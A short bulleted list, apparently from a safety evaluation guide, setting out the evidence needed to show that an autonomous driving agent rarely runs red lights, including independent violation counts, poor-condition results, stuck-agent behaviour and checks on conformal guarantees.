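- A count of true violations, from evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own detector. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent episodes without a single violation. These should all be episodes in which the agent meets a red light, so the testers will probably have to stage them.
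- Separate results for poor conditions, such as dusk, a dirty lens or a light outside the camera's view.
- The share of episodes in which the agent gets stuck, and what it does then. Stopping is safe in front of a junction but not in the middle of one.
- The assumptions behind any claimed guarantee, with a test of each. For a conformal method, the developers should check the error rate of the sets on new episodes from the final policy, and separately for red lights.
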